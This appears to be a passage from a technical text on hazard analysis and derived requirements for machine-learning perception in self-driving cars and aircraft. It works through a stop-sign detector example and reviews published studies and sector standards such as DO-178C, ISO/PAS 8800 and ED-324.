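| Triggering conditions | A clear sky, with the sun low and almost directly behind the sign |
| Path | The planner receives no sign, sends no brake command, and the car keeps its speed |
| Barrier | The map, which normally supplies the sign's position |
| Hazard | The car enters the junction without stopping at the stop sign |
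| Change | In low sun, the car slows down for any junction that nobody has surveyed recently |

The event needs careful wording because missing a sign in only a few frames is usually harmless. The triggering conditions let testers recreate the event and estimate how often it happens. These conditions should also include traffic where it affects the outcome. For example, Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that missing a speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one.

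For each barrier, the team needs a reason to expect it to work when the event occurs. A second camera facing the same sun would be a poor barrier here, although it would protect well against a broken lens. The team may add a requirement, change the design or limit where the car can drive. It may also change nothing, as long as it records why the barriers are good enough.

One way to check a link is to see whether an engineer could use it to predict the effect of a later design change. If the company dropped the map, engineers could search for links that list it as a barrier and find every event that had become more dangerous, which they couldn't do if each link were only a pair of reference numbers.

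### Building the path with a fault tree

To construct a fault tree, analysts put the hazard at the top and repeatedly break it down into causes. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them have to occur together. A small tree for the stop-sign car might look like this:

- The car enters the junction without stopping (OR)
  - The brakes do not respond
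  - The planner sends no brake command (OR)
    - The planner has a bug
    - The planner receives no sign (AND)
      - The map does not supply the sign
      - The detector misses the sign (OR)
        - The sun is low behind it
        - Mud covers the camera
        - A branch hides it

To trace the sunset event, the team starts at "the sun is low behind it" in the fault tree and works upward. The miss passes through the OR gate above it without any other failure, but the AND gate also requires a gap in the map. No other condition is needed for the hazard, so the map is the only barrier on this path.

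A minimal cut set is a combination of causes just sufficient to produce the top event. Failed brakes form a cut set on their own, while the low-sun miss and the map gap form one together. Kästner's *Safety* describes most mitigations as ways to increase the number of independent conditions that must occur before the system becomes hazardous. In a fault tree, that means adding causes to a cut set.

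The tree also shows how to combine probabilities. Analysts multiply them at an AND gate if the causes are independent, and can add them at an OR gate if the causes are rare.

Fault trees work less well when an event is a matter of degree. Suppose the glare clears when the car is 30 metres from the sign. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres before the brakes start to slow it, so stopping in the remaining 16 takes a deceleration of about 6 m/s², twice what the designers planned for. The car might still stop in time, but the car behind might hit it. The tree includes only the event "misses the sign", so an analyst would have to think of late detection and add it separately.

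### Building the path with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst looks for ways in which a controller could give a dangerous command, whether or not anything has broken. The method has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. Here, the loss is death or injury and the hazard is entering the junction without stopping.
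2. Draw the control structure. The planner commands the brakes, the brakes slow the car, and the detector and map provide information to the planner.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Work out scenarios in which the controller would give those commands, or in which the car would not carry out a safe command properly.

In the third step, analysts go through a short list of ways a command can be unsafe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), a handbook chapter on Leveson's work, lists four types of control error. The stop-sign car could make them as follows.

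| Type of control error | The brake command in low sun |
|---|---|
| Missing | The planner sends no command because it receives no sign |
| Incorrect or unsafe | The planner brakes hard for a reflection that looks like a sign |
| Wrong timing | The planner brakes late because the detector finds the sign only at 30 metres |
| Too long or too short | Glare hides the sign halfway through the approach, and the planner releases the brakes |

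The late detection that the fault tree left out appears here because the list prompts the analyst to consider it. The failure in the last row is also easy to overlook in the tree, since the detector found the sign at first.

The fourth step is to ask why the planner would act this way. Dobbe explains that a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it, and a model of the process it controls. According to Leveson, accidents often happen when that model doesn't match reality. The planner's goal is sound and the brakes work, but in low sun the planner cannot observe the sign, and its model represents the junction as empty.

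The detector may send the planner an empty list because the road has no sign or because glare has ruined the image, and the planner treats both cases the same way. The team could therefore require the detector to report when an image is unusable, and require the planner to slow down when that happens. The fault tree would more naturally have led the team to improve the detector or the map.

STPA produces no probabilities, so it can't show whether the low-sun scenario deserves more attention than mud on the camera. A team could use STPA to find the paths to a hazard, then put the important ones into a fault tree to estimate how often they occur.

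### Estimating how often it happens

The following figures for the low-sun path are invented.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Approaches to a stop sign in low sun, per 1,000 miles | 2 |
| Share of those approaches on which the detector misses the sign completely | 0.01 |
| Share of those misses that the map does not correct | 0.1 |
| Share of the resulting entries with cross traffic | 0.3 |

The frequency of the hazard is the product of the first three factors, 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 entries without stopping per 1,000 miles. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.0006 entries into cross traffic, or about one every 1.7 million miles.

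The 0.1 is the easiest factor to get wrong. It should be the share of signs missing from the map among those that the detector missed, but a team might instead find that the map lacks one stop sign in ten overall and enter that figure. Suppose the company builds its map by running the same detector on images from its own cars. Signs that are hard to see in low sun will then often be missing from the map too. If the map fails to correct half of the misses, 0.1 becomes 0.5 and the result rises fivefold to 0.003, or one entry every 330,000 miles.

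The share with cross traffic has a similar problem, because the winter sun is low during rush hour. If cross traffic is present on 60% of these approaches instead of 30%, the result doubles again to 0.006, ten times the original estimate, with no change to the detector.

The miss rate is uncertain too. If the team tested 100 low-sun approaches and saw one miss, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The final figure is therefore too rough to prove that the car is safe, but it helps the team compare remedies. Halving the detector's miss rate would halve the risk, while rebuilding the map from an independent survey could cut the risk by a factor of five.

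### Measuring what an error does

Researchers can estimate the later part of such a path by putting errors into a simulated system and counting the accidents. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) for a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. They altered the list of objects that perception passed to the controller, so the results don't depend on any particular sensor or network. They ran 9,661 simulations with added errors and 8,695 without. Roughly 1% of the simulations without added errors ended in a collision.

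| Added error | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 times |
| Blind region in the field of view | 4.92 times |
| Drift in the perceived angle | 2.52 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 times |
| Delay | 1.81 times |
| Linear drift in position | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

These figures measure how harmful an error is once it occurs. They don't measure how often real systems make each error, because the researchers chose the settings. A delay adds about a fifth as many collisions as a missed vehicle, so it would add as many overall if it happened about five times as often. The controller was also deliberately simple, and a better one might cope with some of the errors.

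Whether an error is dangerous also depends on its direction and timing. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a motor that must keep a pendulum upright, using a network that estimates the pendulum's angle from camera images. If the pendulum leans slightly to the right and the network overestimates the lean, the motor still pushes in the correct direction, but if the network underestimates the lean by the same amount, the motor may do nothing and the pendulum may fall. A standard training method penalises the two errors equally.

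Corso and colleagues calculated how severe the later consequences of each possible error would be in each situation and used the results to train a network that detects other aircraft. They added a penalty for risky errors and generated more training images of the situations where an error would matter most, which were encounters with just enough time left to avoid a collision. Situations in which a collision was already unavoidable received little weight because detecting the other aircraft made no difference.

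Corso and colleagues tested the networks in 1,000 simulated encounters, each of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft took no action. Choosing the images by risk reduced near collisions by 33% compared with ordinary training, and adding the penalty increased the reduction to 37%. The penalty alone helped only slightly. The simulated aircraft flew in straight lines, and the researchers stress that their method does not guarantee safety.

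### From a table of errors to leaving the taxiway

Engineers can use the errors that a network makes in testing instead of inventing them. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, the Boeing taxiing prototype, in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They ran the network on 11,108 images and built a confusion matrix, a table of how often it gave each answer for each true state. They then replaced the camera and network with these frequencies and connected them to simple models of the controller and aircraft. The program PRISM calculated the probability that the aircraft would end up more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

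This is the part of the table for the aircraft's heading:

| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A reader can trace one path to failure by hand using the published model, although the paper does not do so. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. The network estimates that the aircraft is pointing left, so the controller steers right. The aircraft now points right, but the network again estimates that it is pointing left. The controller steers right again, and the aircraft turns past the 35-degree limit. When the network's position estimates are also taken into account, the probability of exceeding the limit within two steering decisions is about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from this path.

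Suppose the network output "straight" every time it now mistakes right for left. Its accuracy for heading would still be 70%, but the probability of failure within two decisions would fall from about 1% to about 0.013%, because right-for-left errors (the 10.7% cell in the table) cause almost all of that risk.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejected images on which the network was likely to be wrong. Accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76% on the remaining images, and the system became safer. They conclude that better accuracy improved safety. That is true here, but the table suggests that safety improved more specifically because the check reduced the dangerous confusion of right with left from 10.7% to 4.8%. By the same hand calculation, this reduction more than halves the two-decision risk.

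The method assumes that the test images represent operating conditions, that those conditions stay the same, and that errors in successive images are independent. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by building a separate table for each environmental condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calculates a worst-case probability of safe operation and checks whether the guarantee holds in a new environment.

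### Working back from the hazard to the network's outputs

Engineers can also start from the hazard and work out which network errors the system can tolerate. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this for TaxiNet in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They first confirmed that the controller kept the aircraft safe when perception was perfect. They then allowed the network to give any answer, however wrong, found every sequence of answers that could lead the aircraft off the taxiway, and ruled those sequences out. The remaining sequences define the weakest condition that a network must meet for the whole system to be safe.

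Suppose the aircraft is on the right-hand side of the taxiway and pointing right. If the network reports this correctly, the controller steers left. The controller also steers left if the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is in the centre and pointing right, or on the right and pointing straight. But if the network reports that the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight, the controller carries straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

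The resulting requirement on the component follows directly from the hazard, unlike the lane detector's accuracy figures. An industry partner uses these conditions to help work out requirements for the network. Engineers can check the conditions against labelled images, or use a version of them to monitor the network's outputs during operation.

Because the monitor doesn't have access to the aircraft's true position, it must reject some sequences that would have been harmless. The calculated probability that the network would violate the condition approached 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. An aircraft that stopped at every violation would therefore rarely finish a long taxi. The guarantee also depends on a simplified model with only three headings and three steering commands.

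### Judging an error while the car is moving

In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) argue that perception errors are too common for a car to brake at every one that it detects. Their method compares the perceived scene with a plausible alternative in which the error has been corrected, and estimates the probability that the current plan is dangerous in the alternative scene, given that it looks safe in the perceived one. If the stop-sign car's map and detector disagree, the alternative scene contains the sign. The sign matters if the car is about to cross the junction, but not if it is about to turn into a driveway before the junction.

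Antonante and colleagues designed 100 simulated scenarios with errors such as missed vehicles, phantom obstacles and wrong speeds. Only 24 ended in a collision. Their method raised an alarm in 22 of those and in 5 of the 76 harmless scenarios. The published rates for the best competing method imply that it also raised an alarm in 22 of the collision scenarios, but in 57 of the harmless ones.

The alarm came 4.72 seconds before the collision on average, but the median was only about 3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers 42 metres in 3 seconds, slightly less than the 46 metres the stop-sign car needs to stop. The task was also easier than it would be on a road, because each alternative scene was the true one with a little noise added, whereas a real car would have to work out the correction from its own sensors. The scenarios were hand-picked, so the 76% of harmless cases is not an estimate of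 how often real perception errors are harmless.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to safety

Recent measurements on recorded driving data suggest that many changes in perception have no effect on the car's decision, and that some improvements make the decision worse. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same object detector at low and high resolution and passed the results to a simple braking controller. The higher resolution changed the controller's score in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across several datasets and driving systems, it worsened the result in 34–62% of the cases where it made any difference.

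In one of their examples, the detector missed a bus outside the car's path when it ran at low resolution. At high resolution, it detected the bus, but the system wrongly placed the bus in front of the car, which then braked hard. This position error had not appeared at low resolution because the detector had missed the bus.

On one dataset, Cong and Luong found that detection quality and decision quality changed in opposite directions in 25–51% of the frames where both changed. They scored single decisions, not whole drives. Their measure also penalises unnecessary braking, so a worse score does not always mean a greater risk of a crash.

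Standard measures such as recall also give trivial and serious errors the same weight. To separate them, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a missed object by the hardest braking it would require, and a phantom object by the total speed the car would lose in reacting to it.

In one recording, a phantom stayed ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking it required was gentle at each moment but added up to a speed reduction of 7.2 m/s, almost enough to stop a car travelling at 8 m/s. In two datasets, 65–93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. Those percentages depend on the thresholds. The researchers recommend their measures for sorting errors, not as a substitute for testing the complete system.

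The harm from an error also depends on where it occurs. According to the model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of a perception failure does more harm on open roads than at junctions when the car is travelling fast, but more harm at junctions when it is travelling slowly, a difference that a single failure rate for all driving would hide.

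Planning software has a similar problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared how closely planners' routes matched recorded human driving with how well the planners drove in simulation. The correlation was weak and not statistically significant (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43), though the sample was too small to rule out a real relationship. A score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which also accounts for factors such as collisions, predicted simulated driving much better across eight planners (ρ = 0.90). So tests on recorded data can be informative if they measure errors by their consequences.

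### Accidents in which no component fails

Leveson raises a more basic objection to tracing component faults. In Dobbe's summary, high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as specified.

The stop-sign car could have such an accident. The detector's developers accept a fairly high miss rate in low sun because they expect the map to supply the signs. The map's developers update it only every three months because they expect the detector to find any new signs. The city puts up a new stop sign, and a week later a car approaches it at sunset. The detector misses the sign, but its requirement allows some misses. The map doesn't show the sign yet, but it is still within its update period. The planner and brakes work correctly, and the car drives through the junction without stopping.

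A low-level event does not have to be a failure. The detector's miss is a wrong output even though the requirement permits it, so the team should record and trace it. The link for the miss would list the map as the barrier, and the link for an outdated map would list the detector. Comparing the two links would show that each component's developers were relying on the other component. A team that recorded only violations of requirements could not make this comparison.

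A bottom-up search doesn't cover every interaction. Two automated cars might both stop correctly at a junction and wait for each other, until an impatient driver behind one of them pulls out to overtake. No component has produced a wrong output, so there is no error to trace upward. Engineers need a top-down method such as STPA to find this kind of accident.

Leveson also criticises explaining accidents as chains of events. According to Dobbe, she argues that such chains draw attention to technical faults and operators' mistakes, and away from wider causes. The link for the missed sign is a chain of this kind, and it could easily end at "the map was out of date" without mentioning that the company had cut its survey budget. A team can continue the chain into the organisation and change a budget or a procedure as a result. But stopping early is tempting when the form has a box for each technical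 step, so Leveson's criticism still partly applies.

### Events that match no listed hazard

Sometimes a team traces an event upwards and finds that it leads to no listed hazard. For example, low sun might reflect off a metal cabinet just beyond a railway crossing, causing the detector to report a stop sign there. The car brakes gently and stops with its rear half on the tracks.

The list contains two hazards for the detector: entering a junction without stopping, and braking hard for a sign that does not exist. The car did neither. The team might close the event as harmless, since engineers often assume a stationary car is safe. Or it might link the event to the nearest hazard, unnecessary braking, and make the car brake more gently, which would not help when a train came.

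The hazard list itself needs to change. For the railway crossing, the team would:

1. check whether the car's state could lead to harm in the worst conditions that might occur where it operates;
2. describe the hazard at the level of the whole car, for example "the car is stationary where other traffic cannot avoid it";
3. write a safety requirement and look for other causes, such as a queue of traffic beyond the crossing;
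4. recheck earlier events that it closed as harmless, because some of them may lead to the new hazard.

The last step matters because the hazard list determines which errors count as dangerous. Corso and colleagues treated false alarms as a matter of efficiency because, they argued, false alarms do not affect collision risk. That was reasonable in a simulation with only two aircraft, but in crowded airspace a manoeuvre to avoid a phantom aircraft might bring the aircraft closer to a real one. In junction simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, phantom vehicles more than doubled the odds of a collision.

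Each new hazard requires more analysis and testing, so managers may object that a project whose hazard list keeps changing will never finish. Stating hazards broadly reduces this problem. "Stationary where other traffic cannot avoid it" covers railway crossings, tunnels and motorway lanes, and will probably cover the next unexpected case of this kind. However, a hazard as broad as "the car hurts someone" would cover every event, and engineers could not tell from it what to prevent.

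## Derived requirements and what sector standards demand

Tracing an event up to a hazard often leads to a new requirement, sometimes one that nothing in the original requirements called for. Suppose the developers of the stop-sign detector find that it does badly on very dark images. They put a filter in front of it and require the filter to reject any image below a set brightness. Hawkins describes a sign detector with a similar stage that can reject images for poor light, noise or dead pixels.

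The vehicle must stop before the junction, and the detector must find the sign in time. The rule that the software must discard dark images follows from neither requirement. It exists only because the designers chose a camera and a network that performs poorly in the dark, and a car that located signs by map alone would not need it.

### What counts as a derived requirement

DO-178C, the guidance on aircraft software, defines a derived requirement as one that arises during software development and either cannot be traced directly to a higher-level requirement, specifies behaviour beyond the higher-level requirements, or both. The brightness rule meets both conditions.

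Some requirements trace upward easily and still add behaviour. Hawkins's car stores the objects it has detected in a database of limited size, so it sometimes has to merge or discard them. A developer might write "when the database is full, delete the object that has gone unseen for longest". This traces to the requirement to keep track of objects, but on a crowded street the car could delete its record of a stop sign hidden behind a lorry. A tool that lists requirements without a parent would not flag this one. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes between two editions of the guidance, explains that the newer definition of a derived requirement depends more on what the requirement says than on whether it has a link. It adds that applying the concept correctly takes an experienced team.

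The term "derived requirement" is confusing. Engineers calculated the detector's 50-metre range from the vehicle's need to stop, so the range is derived in ordinary English, but it isn't a derived requirement in this sense. Rushby, at the research institute SRI, calls the term "peculiar" because these are the requirements that the main top-down process did not derive. He uses it slightly differently, for the changes that systems engineers make to the system requirements after hearing from the software team.

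### Why aviation sends them to the safety assessment

Under DO-178C, developers show that their software correctly implements the system requirements. A separate safety assessment determines whether those requirements make the aircraft safe. As Rushby points out, the software team is therefore arguing for correctness and leaving the safety argument to others. This division of labour works as long as everything in the software comes from requirements that the safety engineers have seen. But developers add derived requirements later, while refining the system requirements into software, so the safety engineers have not seen them.

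The brightness rule shows what could go wrong. Suppose the team tests the detector on 1,000 images that each contain a stop sign, and it finds 882 of the 900 signs in adequate light but only 40 of the 100 in the dark.

| Design | Signs found | Signs missed without warning | Images reported as unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 922 | 78 | 0 |
| Filter; the planner treats a rejected image as an empty road | 882 | 118 | 0 |
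| Filter; the car slows down when it rejects an image | 882 | 18 | 100 |

With either version of the filter, the detector's developers would see its recall on the images it receives rise from 92.2% to 98%. But if the planner treats a rejected image as an empty road, the car misses more signs than before, and if the car slows down instead, it misses far fewer signs without warning. Only someone who knows what the planner does with a rejected image can tell whether the requirement makes the car safer.

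Slowing down has its own risks. A car that brakes hard whenever its camera image goes dark might do so at the entrance to every unlit tunnel, with traffic close behind. The vehicle's safety engineers have a reason to think about tunnels that the detector's developers don't have.

For an aircraft, DO-178C deals with this in four steps:

1. The software developers identify the derived requirement and write it down.
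2. They record why it exists.
3. They pass the requirement and the reason to the systems engineers, including those who carry out the safety assessment.
4. The systems engineers decide whether it affects safety and whether the system requirements have to change.

The previous edition, DO-178B, already required developers to send derived requirements to the safety assessment. The 2011 edition added the other systems engineers as recipients and explicitly required a written reason for each requirement. "Reject dark images" looks like a minor implementation detail without the reason "because the network misses 60% of signs in them". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its engineers and not a statement of policy, tells them to check that the developers sent the requirements. It also tells them to look for explicit feedback from the systems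 engineers, who may not have read the requirements if they haven't responded.

In a 2018 study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the safety argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. They found that the argument relies on an outside safety assessment that receives the derived requirements. Without that assumption, readers might conclude that correct software is the same as safe software.

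There is less evidence on how often the step prevents problems. In *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) examined eight real aviation scenarios and questioned specialists at Boeing and elsewhere. The four main root causes they identified include missing or incorrect requirements and inadequate analysis of the effects of changes. A derived requirement that never reached the safety engineers could contribute to either, but they studied requirements in general and didn't report how many of the problems began that way.

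### Requirements hidden in the data

The brightness rule is easy to pass on because somebody wrote it down. If training data replace low-level requirements, as Banks and Ashmore argue, some derived requirements will be in the data. In Hawkins's example, the dataset had too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so the developers merged those signs into one class to balance the data. As a result, the detector can't distinguish a deer warning from a duck warning. Hawkins also states that the car needs to identify the type of each sign, and a car might reasonably slow down more for deer. Merging the signs is a reasonable way to balance the dataset, but it changes what the component can report, so the developers ought to tell the vehicle's engineers.

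Developers could treat decisions about classes, labels, filters and thresholds as candidate derived requirements. They would have more decisions to record, but most teams already keep some log of how they built a model.

The four steps work only if developers know they have added behaviour. A detector that has learned to rely on street corners has added behaviour too, but no developer chose it, so nobody would record or report it. In conventional code, engineers can use test coverage to look for added behaviour, because code that no requirements-based test reaches may be doing something nobody asked for. Coverage is little help with a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Engineers therefore need the search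 methods and tracing described in the previous two sections to find behaviour that the derived-requirement procedure misses.

### The documents and their status

Most of the documents that apply these ideas to machine learning are new, and several are unfinished.

| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Published in December 2011 and still in use |
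| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less than a full standard |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Trustworthiness of AI in aviation | Proposal, published in November 2025 |
| EASA's concept paper, issue 3 | Guidance on AI for applicants | Proposed issue, published in June 2026 |
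| ER-037 | Intrinsic hazard analysis in aviation | Published in November 2025 |
| NHS supplement to AMLAS | Machine learning in healthcare | Guidance, last edited in February 2023 |

### Road vehicles: two permitted parents

Under ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins summarises it, developers can justify an AI safety requirement by tracing it to a safety requirement that the vehicle's engineers allocated to the AI system, or to an assumption or critical scenario. They can also trace it to a factor or root cause behind a functional insufficiency or triggering condition. The brightness rule does not follow from any allocated requirement, but it traces to a known weakness of the network.

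DO-178C treats a requirement like this as an exception that needs explaining, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 treats it as an ordinary requirement with a different parent. The second approach probably suits machine learning better, because developers discover many of a detector's weaknesses only after training it. If every resulting requirement counted as an exception, exceptions might outnumber the other requirements.

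The developers must also justify each requirement as reasonable. They can argue that it ensures the allocated requirements or that it prevents or mitigates an insufficiency within the AI system. The second argument would justify the brightness rule even if the rule created a new danger outside the detector, with the planner mistaking rejected images for an empty road, because the rule would still address an insufficiency within the detector.

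Two reporting duties offer some protection. Developers must tell the engineers responsible for the surrounding system if the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements or meets them only for part of its input space. A detector that rejects dark images works in only part of its input space, so its developers would have to report that limitation. The vehicle's engineers could then make the car slow down when the detector rejects an image. Hawkins similarly suggests that a rejected image could trigger a safe state in the surrounding system.

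His example also produces a limit of this kind. The chosen model kept its required score of 0.90 until simulated haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. The people designing the car's behaviour can do little with that number until someone converts it into a distance at which a driver could still see a sign. They would then know how thick the fog can get before the car has to slow down or stop.

Developers could still add a requirement without having to report it under either duty if the AI system continued to meet all its existing requirements everywhere. For example, a rule to brighten dim images might help the detector find stop signs but cause another component that uses the same images to misread traffic lights. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires tests of the AI system after it is integrated into the larger system, but these might reveal the problem only if they included traffic lights at dusk.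 DO-178C has a simpler rule that all derived requirements go to the systems engineers, whether or not the developers have recognised a limit or a failure.

### Aviation: where ordinary development hands over

ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint document from SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry. Their committee's 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes the seventh draft. The draft's main new concept is the "ML constituent", a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, which engineers treat as a single unit for assurance. An ML constituent may contain several pieces of hardware and software, or be part of a single piece.

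Systems engineers still identify hazards and write requirements by the existing methods until they reach the constituent, where the new process for data and training begins. The rest of aviation's standards can therefore stay as they are, which makes the document easier to adopt.

Another advantage of including the data processing is that a brightness filter would probably fall inside the constituent, so engineers would judge the filter and the network together. In the invented test above, the constituent receives 1,000 images and detects 882 signs. Its recall is 88.2%, even though the network scores 98% on the images it receives.

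The first issue will cover only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. It will exclude models that keep learning in flight and models trained by reinforcement learning, such as the delivery vehicle's controller. It will also exclude information security and human factors.

The draft also limits how dangerous an error may be. Aviation assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. At level A, that failure would be a catastrophe, usually with the loss of the aircraft. At level C, it might significantly reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload, possibly with injuries. Engineers cannot use the draft if the hazard assessment gives level A or B, which probably rules out a network that a safe landing depends on.

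The limit is a cautious response to the problems with evidence described in earlier sections, but it will leave manufacturers without an agreed standard for the functions where failure has the worst consequences. In Europe they cannot easily proceed without a standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, will initially accept only applications whose learned parts are below levels A and B. EASA also refuses to lower a component's level simply because it is a small part of a larger system.

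One statement in the committee's presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. This may only be shorthand for a slide, but it is open to challenge because a component could pass every averaged threshold and still fail whenever the sun was low, as the lane detector example showed.

In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026 and was still dealing with about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a publication date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information, the use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027, so the first teams to apply the document may not have its worked examples.

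### EASA's proposals and the American alternative

EASA is writing rules while it waits for industry's standard. Its notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. The framework is generic, and *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to incorporate it into the rules for each area of aviation. A paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference lists the 2025 notice and the June concept paper among EASA's recent publications, but no second notice. The current phase of EASA's AI programme runs until 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

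The September paper accepts that engineers may not be able to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down, as they do for conventional systems. It asks instead for evidence about the data, training and performance, clearly linked to the safety assessment. It also suggests questions for regulators to ask, including how an applicant will detect changing data and unexpected behaviour in service. Together these cover both deriving requirements and tracing events to hazards, but the paper doesn't prescribe a method for either.

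EASA's earlier concept papers also use "traceability" in another sense. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants must document how each version of a model was produced, from the raw data to the finished network. If the aircraft misreads a marking, these records can show which images the network learned from. Even extensive records of this kind cannot show whether the misreading could send the aircraft off the runway, so an applicant also needs to trace such errors to system hazards.

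The FAA has started from individual applications. One is a function from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed too much computation. The function is at level D, one step below ED-324's limit, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance.

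This is a useful precedent, though it doesn't involve the hardest parts of the problem. Developers can presumably check the network's answers against the original algorithm, which nobody can do for a stop-sign detector. According to the FAA's guide to DO-178C, developers of level D software also no longer have to satisfy the objectives on low-level requirements, including derived ones. The lack of written low-level requirements, a major difficulty for learned components, therefore matters much less at this level.

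### Hazards that come with a technology

Most of the analysis so far has examined how a function, such as stopping or steering, could fail. Intrinsic hazard analysis starts with the technology and identifies the dangers it brings whatever its function. For example, a lithium battery can catch fire whether it powers a pump or a display. Listing the ways a display can fail to show the right speed would not reveal that hazard.

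EUROCAE's *NEWSblog November 2025* (2025) announced ER-037, industry guidance on including this analysis in aircraft development and safety assessment. The analysis is a natural source of derived requirements. For example, "contain a battery fire" follows from the choice of battery rather than from the display's function. Engineers could apply the same analysis to a neural network. These networks are inherently prone to confident wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs, so a team could write a requirement to deal with such errors before observing any.

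### Healthcare: the clinic as the system

The UK's National Health Service added healthcare guidance to an existing method, AMLAS. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* defines the system as the whole clinical pathway, including the technology, the staff and the information that passes between them. Manufacturers must identify the hazards of that pathway before they write requirements for the model. The guidance lists six techniques they can choose from, including HAZOP. It recommends involving clinicians, because engineers alone are unlikely to identify the hazards correctly or in time.

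It also calls for manufacturers to write a safety requirement about data drift, which happens when patients or diseases come to differ from those in the training data. This is a derived requirement, although the guidance doesn't use the term. No clinical hazard mentions training data, and the requirement exists because the manufacturer chose a model that stays fixed after training. It makes sense to give the requirement to every manufacturer in advance, since they all face the problem. The guidance is less clear about where the evidence belongs, because its summary table points to one part of the AMLAS argument and its text to another.

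The guidance contradicts the aviation committee's slide on performance. It warns that high performance is not the same as safe performance, because a model can score well overall while missing rare forms of a disease that hardly appear in the data. Manufacturers must explain why each performance measure they choose matters for patients.

The guidance relies mainly on monitoring for the upward direction. The manufacturer and the hospital must agree who watches the model, who manages changes, and what happens if its performance declines. The guidance has no equivalent of DO-178C's rule about derived requirements, and one would help. Suppose an app that assesses photographs of skin rejects any that are too dark. It might reject more photographs of patients with dark skin, and some of those patients might not try again. A clinician could see that risk at once, but only if told about the rejection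 rule.

### What the rules leave open

All these approaches start from system hazards and expect some information to return from the component. They give much less guidance on how to determine whether a particular finding matters. DO-178C deliberately leaves this open by setting objectives and letting applicants propose their own activities for meeting them, subject to the regulator's approval. That flexibility is valuable when the technology changes, but two teams could send the same derived requirement to their safety engineers and get very different amounts of analysis.

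Holloway and Graydon make a more fundamental criticism. For level D software, DO-178C requires evidence that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and are accurate and consistent, but neither the guidance nor its supporting material explains why that evidence is enough. The guidance often omits the reasons for its own requirements, even though engineers must justify their derived requirements. This gap is more serious for machine learning, because a committee that wants to replace an objective written for conventional code must first know its purpose.

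The other common concern is the work involved, since many of the derived requirements sent to the safety engineers will turn out to be trivial, such as the format of a log file. It seems better to send short descriptions of everything and let the safety engineers decide which ones need a full analysis, because the brightness rule would look trivial to many developers if they filtered the list first. Retraining adds to the work, since each new version may have different limits and need different filters.

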